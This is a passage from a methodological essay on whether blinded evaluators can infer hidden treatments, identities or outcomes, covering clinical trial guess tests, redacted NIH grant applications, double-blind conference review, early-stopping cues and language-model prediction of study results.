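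The procedure of collecting guesses and reasons, changing the writing rules, and testing again can easily be applied to hidden outcomes. The conclusion about habits is harder to apply. CAP compares two arms, so if reviewers make the same assumption about both, any resulting mistakes should affect both alike. A review of one doctor's decision has no second arm, so the error doesn't cancel out. Evaluators who assume that every file ended badly may mark every doctor too harshly, even though their guesses reveal no leakage. In such reviews, the overall share of "bad" guesses is worth checking as well as the difference between groups.

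### The dispute over testing

Williams and colleagues said they had not set out to measure the success of blinding formally. They cited a change in CONSORT, the main guidelines for reporting randomised trials. The 2001 version asked researchers who had evaluated the success of blinding to report how they did it. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) urged CONSORT to require an assessment from every trial that uses blinding. CONSORT instead removed the text the following year. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) explained in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* that the group did so because there was little empirical evidence for the practice and because of "theoretical concerns about the validity of any such assessment".

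David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine and the best-known critic of these tests, called testing for blindness a "mug's game". Sackett (2007), in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, observed that very few blinded trials reported a test and that even researchers who favoured testing did not insist on it. Webster and colleagues trace the case against testing to his example of a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so when a patient did well they tended to assume that the patient was taking it. Aspirin worked better, so their guesses were wrong more often than chance would predict, even though nobody had broken the blinding.

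Webster and colleagues reply that mistaken beliefs can still bias a trial. If clinicians' expectations differ between the groups, they may treat or assess the groups differently, whether or not those expectations are correct. If expectations are the same in both groups, the test will show that too. I don't think Sackett's example refutes this reply, but the reply doesn't explain what caused the difference in beliefs.

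One of Webster and colleagues' own examples has this problem. In a trial of vitamin C for colds, patients could taste the difference between the vitamin and the placebo. The vitamin seemed to help overall but not among patients who had remained blinded, and Webster and colleagues treat this as a demonstration of why testing matters. They may well be right, but the same result could appear without any bias. If vitamin C had worked, patients who recovered quickly might have guessed from their recovery that they were taking it. The "blinded" group would then have lost those patients and kept the ones the vitamin had not helped.

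Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, tested how much it matters when participants are asked to guess their treatment. Endometrial scratching takes a small sample from the lining of the womb, and the trials tested whether it helped couples to conceive. The researchers randomly assigned 293 women to guess either soon after the procedure or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant, and 278 of them gave a guess. Scratching had no detectable effect on pregnancy, yet in the late group 14 of the 17 women who had become pregnant guessed that they had received it, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant. Some women seem to have inferred their treatment from the outcome, as Sackett worried they would.

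But it was not the main reason for the unblinding. In the scratching arm, Bang's index was 0.60 among women who guessed early and 0.41 among those who guessed late. Scratching hurt more than the sham (average pain scores of 4.5 and 1.4 out of 10), and women in the scratching arm who had more pain were more likely to guess correctly. Asking women early on which treatment they thought they had received, and why, would have revealed most of this without any pregnancy data.

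*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* leaves tests of blinding off the checklist because participants and clinicians often know how the patient fared by the time they guess which treatment was given, so their guesses may reflect accurate assumptions about the treatment. It encourages researchers who run a test to report the findings completely, with their limitations. Webster and colleagues ask for much the same, but the two sides still disagree on whether the guidelines should actively recommend reporting.

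### Adapting the test to a hidden outcome

Sackett's objection takes a different form when the outcome is hidden, because evaluators can still infer it from the quality of the decision. Uneven outcomes cause another problem, which is easier to address first.

Suppose 92 of 100 manuscripts report positive results and a reviewer guesses "positive" every time. Bang's index will be 1 for the positive manuscripts and −1 for the others, which sum to zero, and James's index will be 0.5. Both indices correctly show that the guesses were unrelated to the results, whereas the 92% accuracy could be mistaken for a sign that blinding failed. A more useful measure is the rate at which reviewers guess "positive" when the result is positive, minus the rate at which they do so when it is not.

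Even this gap can miss a leak if one outcome is rare. In the earlier long-note example, the cue raised the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 43%. A sensible evaluator who noticed it would still guess that the case had ended well, so a yes-or-no test would miss the leak. The panel can ask for a probability instead, or it can test the redaction on a pool with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes and tell the evaluators so. In an equal pool, the same note raises the chance of a bad outcome from 50% to 75%, which is enough to change the guess.

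Neither remedy separates leakage from foresight. For that, the test needs a comparison group whose members see only what the decision-maker knew or could have looked up. The steps are as follows:

1. Someone who does not know the outcomes prepares a sheet of decision-time facts for each case, using entries stored before the decision.
2. The panel randomly assigns evaluators to two groups. The comparison group receives the sheets, and the test group receives the same sheets plus the redacted files.
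3. Both groups guess the outcomes, and no evaluator sees the same case twice.
4. The panel calculates the gap for each group and subtracts the comparison group's gap from the test group's.

In the invented hospital described earlier, sound decisions lead to harm 10% of the time and poor ones 30%. In a pool with equal numbers of good and bad endings, poor decisions account for 75% of the bad endings and 44% of the good ones. Even if nothing has leaked, evaluators who recognise the poor decisions and predict harm only from those will predict it 31 percentage points more often for bad endings than for good ones. Bang's index for the bad endings will be 0.50, which either cut-off would count as failed blinding.

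Suppose the test group predicts harm in 85% of the bad endings and 40% of the good ones, a gap of 45 points. The 14 extra points are evidence of leakage, but they are not conclusive in a small test. With 100 guesses about each kind of ending in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, even if every guess is independent. With 400, it is about 9 points. The larger test requires 1,600 guesses in total, which a busy review panel will struggle to collect, so it may only be able to detect large leaks.

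The fact sheets are the weakest part of the design. If a sheet omits something the decision-maker saw, and the redacted file includes it, the test will count legitimate evidence as a leak. The comparison group also has less to read, so it may predict badly for lack of context. Both problems make the leakage look larger than it is. Asking the test group for reasons is again the best check, because it helps show whether an evaluator relied on evidence the decision-maker had, such as the patient's grey skin on arrival, or on a leak, such as a missing discharge letter.

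### Using a machine to guess

Software can make far more guesses than a panel of doctors. One option is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. The auditor trains it on redacted files with known outcomes, then uses it to predict the outcomes of other files. Each patient's files must all go into the same set, training or test, or the program may recognise the patient. The other option is to use a language model, with no further training, to estimate the probability of a bad outcome from each file.

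The auditor still needs a comparison, because a program that predicts deaths from redacted files may simply have recognised very sick patients. The auditor should therefore run the program once with the decision-time facts alone and once with the redacted text added. If the predictions are probabilities, the auditor can estimate the leakage in bits, the unit used in the earlier definition. For each run, the auditor takes the base-2 logarithm of the probability the program gave to the true outcome in each case, then averages these over the cases. The rise in the average when the text is added is the estimate. Apart from sampling error, it would equal the true leakage if the program made the best possible use of its information in both runs. Real programs will fall short of that, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

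When the text improves prediction, the auditor can look for the cue by removing one feature at a time. If the improvement disappears once every file has the same length, length was probably the problem. This is a mechanical version of what CAP's researchers did with their reviewers' reasons, and it can find cues that people use without noticing. It can also find cues that no person would use. For example, a program might detect that one clerk puts two spaces after a full stop and handles mostly fatal cases, which will hardly influence a human evaluator. A guess test with people is still necessary to learn whether they pick up on these cues.

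A language model may remember the result of a public case or study, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the redacted text gave the result away. Lu and Setiawan partly check for this by using a control model whose training ended before the events. Memory is less of a concern with a private hospital file.

A failure to predict the outcome is harder to interpret than a success, because it shows only that one program, with a certain number of files, found nothing it could use. If one file in a hundred mentions a post-mortem, a classifier trained on 300 files will have about three examples and may learn nothing from them, but a doctor who reads the word once will know that the patient died. A language model is more likely to interpret the word correctly, but it may miss a slight difference in length that a classifier would detect. Running both covers more of the possible leaks.

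An auditor can also measure how sensitive the test is by adding a known cue to copies of some files, such as a mention of the bereaved family in 5% of the fatal cases, and repeating the whole procedure. If the program misses the planted cue, its failure to find a leak in the original files doesn't rule out one of the same size.

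## Guess tests in practice: how often evaluators see through blinding

Researchers rarely check whether evaluators saw through the blinding. *Blinded trials taken to the test* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2007) examined 1,599 blinded clinical trials and found that only 31, about 2%, reported a test of the blinding. The trial teams considered the blinding successful in 14 of the 31. These results are a poor basis for estimating a general failure rate, because each team set its own standard of success, and teams that test and publish may differ from those that don't. Many trial reports even omit who was blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 622 anaesthesiology trials, of which only 14% explicitly stated whether the participants, care providers and data collectors were blinded.

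In these trials, the hidden fact is usually the treatment. Most other guess tests come from peer review, where the hidden fact is the identity of the author or applicant. Guess tests of a hidden outcome are very rare, so nearly all the evidence on how often evaluators see through outcome blinding is indirect.

### Grant applications without names

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, paid for one of the largest tests. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 real applications that the NIH had already reviewed. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists whose applications matched those on earlier scores and other features, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random.

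A team of 25 people removed names, institutions and other identifying details, which took two to eight hours per application and another two to four hours of checking. Six new reviewers then assessed each application, three in its original form and three in its redacted form. They wrote a critique and gave a score before guessing the applicant's race, institution, career stage and name. In all, 2,116 reviewers produced 7,155 reviews. Their guesses about race were as follows:

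| Format and applicant's race | Guessed Black | Guessed white | Other or no guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Black | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Original, white | 2% | 93% | 4% |
| Redacted, Black | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| Redacted, white | 2% | 87% | 11% |

Redaction halved the rate of correct guesses for Black applicants and barely changed it for white ones. Only 2.3% of NIH applicants in 2020 were Black, so a reviewer with no information will sensibly guess "white". When redaction removes a cue, reviewers guess "white" more often, so their guesses become less accurate for Black applicants but stay accurate for white ones. The difference therefore does not mean that redaction hid race only for Black applicants.

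The same base rate makes overall accuracy misleading. Reviewers who guessed applicants' race from redacted applications were right 70% of the time, but answering "white" every time would have been right 67% of the time. They guessed "Black" for 28% of the Black applicants and only 2% of the white ones, so some information about race survived the redaction. This gap was 26 percentage points, compared with 56 for the original applications.

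The base rate also affects how reliable a particular guess is. A third of the applicants in the experiment were Black, and when reviewers of redacted applications guessed "Black" they were right 88% of the time. If 2.3% of the applicants had been Black and reviewers had guessed "Black" at the same rates for each group, those guesses would have been right only about a quarter of the time. A hospital that tests its redaction on equal numbers of deaths and survivors should expect a similar drop in ordinary cases, where deaths are rarer.

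Guesses of names are easier to interpret, because a reviewer is very unlikely to pick the right scientist out of thousands by luck. Redacting each application took up to 12 hours, but reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews. They named the wrong one in 6% and did not guess in the rest. The rate of correct identification was 27% for the randomly chosen white applicants and 19% for each of the other two groups. More of the randomly chosen applicants were renewing existing grants, which may have made their work easier to recognise.

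Reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Redaction hardly changed the average for Black applicants, which went from 4.13 to 4.17. It made the average worse for the matched white applicants, from 3.89 to 4.05, and for the random white applicants, from 3.76 to 4.01. The racial difference in scores shrank by about half in both comparisons. This change was statistically significant in the comparison with the random group, but not in the matched comparison (p = 0.17), which the researchers had registered in advance as their main test.

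Nakamura and colleagues give two possible reasons why white applicants did worse under redaction. Reviewers may normally give extra credit to scientists and institutions with strong reputations, and redaction removed that credit. Or the applicants may have written for readers who would know who they were. A leading user of a technique, for example, might have left out methodological detail, which made the proposal look incomplete without the name. Blinding makes review fairer if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, the effect should fade as applicants learn to write for blinded reviewers. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody wrote these applications to be read anonymously.

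### Guessing who wrote a paper

At many computer science conferences, authors anonymise their own papers. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) collected guesses from reviewers at three 2016 conferences on software and programming languages. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew at least one author and, if so, whom. In 17% of the 2,819 reviews, the reviewer correctly named at least one author.

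| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that named an author correctly | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Guesses that were correct | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Acceptance rate, no guesses | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Acceptance rate, at least one correct guess | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Acceptance rate, only wrong guesses | 23% | 25% | 25% |

The failure rate is higher per paper than per review. Most reviews contained no correct guess, but every paper had at least three reviewers, and at OOPSLA half of the papers had at least one who recognised an author. This matters for any panel that discusses its cases, because one member who sees through the blinding can tell the others.

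Some papers were much easier to recognise than others. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses. When ASE reviewers explained their guesses, they cited the paper's topic 75 times, references to earlier work, data or code 31 times, and having read or reviewed a draft 21 times. Organisers can remove a careless reference, but they can't remove the paper's topic. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers, but they weren't reliably more accurate than those who called themselves knowledgeable. Some committee members were also sure that a particular colleague had written a paper, but were wrong.

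The guess was optional, so a blank could mean that the reviewer had no idea or skipped the question. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, describes a theoretical computer science conference, ITCS 2023, that gave reviewers three options instead. Of the 451 reviews in his main analysis, 24% came from reviewers who said they knew the authors, 19% from those who said they had "a reasonable guess" and 56% from those who said they had no idea. These are self-reports, and they can't be checked because the form did not ask reviewers to name the authors.

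Some of these reviewers will have learned the authors' names outside the review, which redacting the paper can't prevent. Shah cites a study of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, where authors had posted just over half of the submissions online, and 21% of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. In another study he cites, more than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

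### Assessors who guess the treatment

In a clinical trial, the person who rates a patient's recovery may guess the treatment from the recovery itself. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) examines this in IMS III, a stroke trial. All the patients received a clot-dissolving drug, and two-thirds were also assigned to a procedure inside the blocked artery. Ninety days later, assessors who had not been directly involved in the acute treatment rated each patient's disability and then guessed whether the patient had been assigned to the procedure.

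Assessors correctly guessed the assigned group for 267 of 459 patients, or 58%. Van der Ende and colleagues compare this with 50%, but an assessor who answered "procedure" every time would have been right for about 66% of the patients. The difference between the groups is more informative. Assessors guessed "procedure" for 60% of the patients assigned to it and 46% of the others, a gap of 14 percentage points.

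They were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were "very sure" about 28 patients and guessed correctly for 86% of them. They were somewhat sure about 105 and correct for 67%. They were not sure about the remaining 326, and their 53% accuracy for that group was close to chance. Most of the information about treatment was therefore in a minority of cases, as it was at PLDI.

The most common reason for a guess, given for about 60% of patients, was that the patient's symptoms had improved. Assessors often expect the new treatment to work. In *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, 14 of the 18 assessors who answered a survey predicted that the extra training would improve patients' scores. Sackett warned that such expectations can shape guesses even when the blinding is intact.

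*The first 100 patients in the SUN(^_^)D trial* (Shimodera, Kato and colleagues, 2012) reports that assessors in a Japanese antidepressant trial guessed patients' treatments no better than chance. The assessors interviewed patients by telephone without knowing the treatment or how far into the trial the patient was. The paper measures agreement between their guesses and the actual treatments with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. Kappa was −0.19 for the first stage of treatment (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.04) and −0.04 for the second.

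Shimodera and colleagues took this to confirm that the blinding had worked, which seems right, although the task was hard. The first stage compared 50 and 100 milligrams a day of the same drug, and evaluators may find it hard to tell two doses apart by telephone. Of 90 guesses at that stage, 23 named an option from the wrong stage of the trial. The negative kappa could come from a mistaken hunch, like the one in Sackett's aspirin example. It could also be due to chance, because only 16 of the patients were at clinics assigned to the lower dose.

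A Swiss trial of a massage-like back treatment, *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, also found that assessors' guesses were close to chance. Bang's index was 0.09 for the active treatment and −0.10 for the control. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, and another had values of 0.27 and −0.23, as we would expect from someone who favours one answer regardless of which treatment the patient received. With so few assessors, one person's habits can noticeably affect the result.

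The closest of these tests to outcome-blind evaluation used manuscripts instead of patients. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly chose which papers at a Spanish medical journal got an extra statistical reviewer. They also randomly varied whether the journal suggested a reporting checklist to the reviewers. Two evaluators rated each paper before and after revision without knowing which kind of review it had received.

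The evaluators agreed on a guess about the statistician for 79 of 99 papers and were right about 61% of them. They guessed about the checklist for 75 papers and were right about 65%. Only their accuracy about the checklist is clearly above chance. They based their guesses on the changes they saw in each paper, which no one could have hidden because the evaluators had to rate them.

### How much information gets through

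These tests use different questions and statistics, so their headline percentages are not comparable. The table therefore uses the gap described above, which is how much more often evaluators give an answer when it is true than when it is false. "Don't know" counts as not giving the answer. If some evaluators knew the hidden fact and the others guessed without any information, the gap would equal the share who knew. The table covers the tests above and the cause-of-death reviews in *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee*, the CAP study.

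| Test | Hidden fact | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, redacted applications | Applicant's race | 26 |
| Cobo and colleagues, checklist | Type of review | about 23 |
| CAP, before tighter rules | Trial arm | 19 |
| Cobo and colleagues, statistician | Type of review | about 17 |
| van der Ende and colleagues | Treatment | 14 |
| CAP, after tighter rules | Trial arm | 3 |
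| Swiss back-treatment trial | Treatment | about 0 |
| Shimodera and colleagues, first stage | Drug dose | −11 |

In these tests, leakage ranged from undetectable to the equivalent of about one evaluator in four knowing the answer. The smaller studies have wide margins of error, and eight results from six studies are not a random sample of blinded research. In practice, evaluators mostly had partial information rather than certain knowledge. In the stroke trial, they were both very sure and correct about only 24 of 459 patients (5%).

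The problem looks worse when measured by the number of studies affected. Blinding was successful in 14 of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 31 trials. *Blinding Measured* reviewed 54 acupuncture trials and judged that 33, or 61%, might have been adequately blinded, but the guessers were patients, who can feel the needles, so the result is weak evidence about someone reading a file. Together, the two reviews suggest that researchers who test blinding find it adequate roughly half the time. It would be unwise to assume a better rate for studies that haven't tested it.

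Some researchers expect from the start that blinding will sometimes fail. In the protocol for *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, which tests a faster way to rule out heart attacks, a blinded committee has full access to the cardiac departments' patient files. The researchers accept that the files will sometimes reveal a patient's group.

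### Does seeing through the blinding change the rating?

A correct guess does harm only if it affects the evaluator's judgment. The best evidence that knowing the hidden information can affect judgment comes from studies that gave it to some evaluators and withheld it from others. Le Goues and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference in which reviewers who could see authors' names were 1.76 times as likely as those who couldn't to recommend accepting papers by famous authors. Ballantyne and Celniker's *No Peeking* describes a field experiment in which reviewers were more likely to recommend accepting a Nobel Prize winner's manuscript when they saw the prizewinner's name than when they saw a little-known author's name or no name.

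Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, gathered 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of the outcomes required subjective judgment.

But other studies have found little or no effect. Parmar and colleagues (2010), in *Cardiovascular outcome ascertainment was similar using blinded and unblinded adjudicators*, looked at 116 cardiovascular events that reviewers judged again with the patient's race and region visible. The verdicts were similar. The criteria for diagnosing a heart attack are fairly firm, and reviewers may have had no strong expectations about race or region to sway them.

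Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials with and without blinding across 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence of an average difference in estimated effects. This conflicts with the 36% figure, though the two studies made different comparisons. Separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, which can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients gives a cleaner comparison, but the trials that use both may be the ones where researchers most feared bias.

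In all of these studies, evaluators were told the answer. Evaluators who only suspect it are harder to study, because suspicion and rating can each cause the other. In the stroke trial, correct guesses went with better recovery among patients assigned to the procedure and worse recovery among the rest. Biased rating could produce this pattern, but so could assessors assuming that patients who did well had undergone the procedure, since they would then guess correctly for treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who did not. Van der Ende and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the suspicion or the rating came first, and they recommend asking for a guess both before and after the assessment.

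At PLDI, reviewers accepted 7% of papers that attracted no guesses, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. Papers with only wrong guesses did as well as those with a correct one, so the higher acceptance rate for correctly guessed papers may not show that recognised authors had an advantage. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who liked a paper were more inclined to attribute it to someone they knew of. Reviewers could also have favoured a paper because they wrongly believed that someone eminent had written it. At ASE, guesses made no difference to acceptance.

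Shah's conference comes closest to comparing reviewers who knew who the authors were, had a guess, or had no idea. After submitting a review, each reviewer saw the authors' names and could change the score. If the names affected scores, reviewers who had no idea should have made the most changes. They changed 7.5% of their scores, compared with 8.0% among those who had a guess and 5.5% among those who already knew. These differences are well within what chance would produce, and the changes did not favour authors from higher-ranked institutions.

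This is good evidence that revealing a name rarely makes reviewers revise a score they have already submitted. It doesn't show that the name would have had no influence if they had seen it before scoring, because people tend to stand by a first judgment, and these reviewers knew someone would analyse their changes. It does support locking a rating before revealing anything.

Two other studies checked whether correct guesses could explain their main results. In one, Nakamura and colleagues dropped the reviews that had correctly named the applicant, and their estimates hardly changed. Recognizing applicants by name therefore does not explain the racial difference that remained after redaction, although reviewers could still have formed an impression of the applicant's institution. Reviewers who guessed that the institution received little NIH funding gave scores almost half a point worse, even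 after adjustment for its actual funding. They had scored the application before guessing, so a weak proposal may have prompted the guess.

Cobo and colleagues found that adding a statistical reviewer raised a paper's quality by 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180. When they analysed the papers separately according to whether the evaluators guessed that a statistician had reviewed them, the gain was 5.9 points. If the evaluators had been scoring papers higher because of those guesses, the gain should have shrunk. The study had only two evaluators, so the finding may not apply to others.

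There is good evidence that telling evaluators a hidden fact can change their ratings, particularly when the judgment is subjective. There is no comparable evidence that guessing the fact correctly has the same effect, mainly because researchers have recorded guesses but have not experimentally varied what evaluators suspect.

### Tests of hidden outcomes

The clearest example of a guess test for a hidden outcome is in the Norwegian study of breech births, *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*. Its two outside examiners had to guess whether the child had died or survived in every delivery. The published results do not include how often they were right.

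Guess tests are lacking even though researchers do sometimes hide outcomes. For *The mother during pregnancy and the puerperium*, staff extracted data from obstetric records without being told which pregnancies the researchers had selected because of what later happened to the child. In *Surfactant therapy for acute respiratory failure in children*, two reviewers rated the methods of clinical trials while blinded to the results. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* found that published authors disagreed about such blinding. Some wanted data extractors blinded to a study's endpoints, while others thought extractors needed to know the endpoints to do the job well. The experts consulted for the paper strongly rejected blinding as a factor in accuracy.

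Tests that hid a treatment or an identity show that careful redaction often leaves usable cues, that a few files may account for much of the leakage, and that rewriting the summaries can reduce it. These findings should carry over reasonably well to hidden outcomes because they depend on how people read documents.

Guess rates for randomly assigned treatments are not a benchmark for guesses about outcomes, because legitimate evidence can predict an outcome but not a random assignment. An accuracy of 58% would suggest a leak if evaluators were guessing a treatment assigned by coin toss. In the invented hospital described earlier, the same accuracy in guessing outcomes would be below the 66% that evaluators comparing pairs of files could reach without any leak.

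The sources of leakage differ as well. Reviewers recognise authors because research fields are small and papers circulate online, but neither reason applies to a private hospital file. However, a death often leads staff to write extra notes, and a grant applicant's race has no similar effect on an application. The rate for outcomes could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

It is also unclear how ratings change when evaluators only suspect a bad outcome. Van Sassen and colleagues found that trainees lost about one mark in ten when supervisors were told of a bad outcome, but the experiment did not include supervisors who merely suspected one. A hospital could test this by giving two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same file without the outcome, and adding a cue, such as a second page of late notes, to one group's copy. The extra page would have to add nothing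 relevant to the quality of the decision, so that any difference in marks came from what the reviewers inferred about the outcome.

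## Prediction studies: what a study's methods give away

A finished paper's methods section is written after the data come in, so it can leak the results even when they have been removed. Much of it describes the original plan, which cannot leak a result that did not yet exist. The rest describes what the researchers ended up doing, some of it because of what the data showed. For a study, D is everything the researchers knew before they collected data, including earlier findings and their own design, and T is the manuscript without its results.

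### Details that depend on the result

If a team planned to test 60 people and reports 83, recruitment may have gone well, or the team may have analysed the first 60, narrowly missed a statistically significant result, and added people until it got one. Button and colleagues' list of questionable ways to reach significance includes collecting more data, removing an outlier, transforming a variable, switching the outcome measure, and adding or removing the factors that an analysis adjusts for. All of these can leave traces in a methods section. The traces mostly point to a positive result, because researchers who use these methods tend to stop once they have one.

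Exclusions can look odd in the same way. If a team drops every response slower than 2.35 seconds, a reviewer may wonder how many other limits it tried. Dropout is harder to deal with because the treatment can cause it. If 30 of 100 patients left the treatment group and 8 of 100 left the control group, side effects are a likely reason. If the numbers are reversed, the control patients may have given up because they weren't getting better. A redactor can't simply delete these figures, because reviewers need to know about uneven dropout that could bias the comparison.

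Unplanned tests often suggest that the main result was disappointing. If a trial report describes a late analysis of patients under 50, a reader may suspect that the treatment didn't work for patients in general. Other extra analyses suggest a positive result. Findley and colleagues observe that researchers with a significant finding can re-run the analysis with different measures and statistical models to show that the finding persists, but that doing so adds little to a null result. Researchers with a null result have to argue instead that their study had enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Findley and colleagues raise this to explain why null results are hard to publish, but a reviewer who knows these habits can also infer a positive result from a long list of robustness checks, or a null result from a long defence of statistical power.

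A second experiment can reveal the result of the first. If Experiment 2 tests whether "the effect" disappears when participants are distracted, Experiment 1 must have found an effect. Deleting the results of both experiments doesn't hide this, because the design of the second makes sense only if the first found the effect. The redactor would have to remove Experiment 2, and the reviewers would be judging only half of the study.

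The hypothesis may also have changed after the results came in. Button and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes fit a new hypothesis to a chance result and present it as the one they set out to test. If a study predicts that a training course will help only women over 40, the team probably didn't start with that prediction. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) looked for signs of this practice in 12 Registered Reports and 12 ordinary articles and found them only in the ordinary articles. The sample is very small, and O'Mahony says the finding needs replication.

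No experiments seem to have measured how much each of these details helps a reviewer guess the result. For early stopping, though, the trial's rules make it possible to calculate how informative the cue is.

### A trial that stopped at 200

Suppose a trial planned to recruit 400 patients and to analyse the data once after the first 200. The manuscript, with its results removed, reports 200 patients. What a reviewer can infer about the results depends on which reasons for stopping early the trial allowed.

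Suppose half of all such trials test a treatment that works and half test one that doesn't, and that a full trial would detect a real benefit 80% of the time. A trial can stop early for benefit only if the treated group is ahead by at least 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. At 400 patients, a lead of 1.98 standard errors is enough for a positive result. The early threshold is stricter because looking at the data twice increases the risk of a false positive.

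With an effective treatment, the lead at 400 patients averages 2.8 standard errors. At 200 patients it averages 2.8/√2, or 1.98, and passes the early threshold in about 21% of trials. With a useless treatment, the lead passes that threshold in about 0.3% of trials. About 105 of 1,000 trials therefore stop early for benefit.

Some trials also stop for futility, when the treatment looks unlikely to succeed. Suppose trials stop if the treated group is doing no better than the control group at 200 patients. Useless treatments meet this condition half the time and effective ones about 2% of the time, so another 262 trials stop early. The table gives the approximate chance that the result is positive.

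| Reasons for stopping early | Before seeing the sample size | If 200 reported | If 400 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | 41% | 100% | 34% |
| Benefit or futility | 41% | 29% | 48% |

A sample size of 200 completely reveals the result under the first rule, but makes a positive result less likely under the second. Recruiting all 400 patients is also a cue, and its direction also depends on the rule. The sample size is useful to a reviewer who has read the stopping rule, but one who assumes that trials stop only for success could be badly wrong.

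A trial may also stop early because it ran out of money or patients, which makes early stopping a weaker cue to the result. The safest redaction is to give reviewers the planned number of patients and the stopping rule but withhold the number enrolled. The journal has to do this for every trial, or the omission will show which ones stopped early.

### How often the hypothesis is supported

Reviewers can often guess a result without any of these details. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 Registered Reports and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

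Always answering "supported" is therefore very likely to be right for ordinary articles, whereas for Registered Reports the best fixed answer, "not supported", is right only 56% of the time. The result of an ordinary article carries about 0.24 bits of uncertainty, and that of a Registered Report about 0.99. Hiding an ordinary article's results conceals little, because there was already little doubt about them.

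The gap is smaller in some other comparisons. *Preregistration in practice* cites two that grouped Registered Reports with other preregistered studies, which had a plan filed in advance. Positive results made up 64% of the preregistered publications and 79% of the rest in the first comparison, and 48% and 66% in the second. O'Mahony matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles and again found that the Registered Reports supported fewer hypotheses. The difference is in the same direction each time, but 96% is at the high end for ordinary articles.

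It is unclear whether a high base rate counts as foresight or leakage. Researchers tend to test ideas they expect to be right, and a reviewer who relies on that is using foresight. But results also influence which studies researchers write up. Button and colleagues cite an analysis of 221 social-science studies in which researchers were more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Of 26 authors who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they thought it had little chance of publication. A finished manuscript is therefore a cue that the result was strong, much as referral for review is a cue that a patient did badly.

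If ordinary studies began with the same 44% chance of a positive result as Registered Reports, and selection alone raised the published share to 96%, positive studies would have to be about 30 times as likely as the others to be published. Selection is unlikely to be that strong. Scheel and colleagues think Registered Reports may have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, in which case ordinary studies start with a better chance than 44%.

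The guess-test corrections described earlier keep a reviewer from getting credit for always answering "positive", but a reviewer who assumes every result is positive may still judge every manuscript a little too kindly.

### Predicting results from a description

Several research teams have given people or language models a description of a study and asked them what it found. The scores of these people and models help set the no-leak baseline that a guess test needs. A correct prediction can come from foresight, a detail that leaked into the description, or recall of the published result.

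Recall is the easiest of these to overlook. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. When the simulated participants made decisions in groups, the treatment moved their choices in the same direction as real people's in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The original experiments also appeared in 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned about them in training. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether simulations could help researchers choose which experiments to run, and a proper test of that requires an experiment that nobody has run yet.

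They also cite earlier successes at predicting scientific results, including work by Luo and colleagues on neuroscience. Those studies tested older models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Three newer projects tried harder to exclude recall.

**Experiments in the natural sciences.** *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents 405 prediction tasks built from recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology. Each task describes the experimental set-up and the measurements, and the outcome must be predicted as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models tested were right on 14% to 26% of the tasks, and human experts on about 20%.

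These scores are low, and the weakest models did little better than blind guessing. Two-fifths of the tasks were multiple-choice questions with three or four options, so someone who guessed at those and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%, assuming one right option per question.

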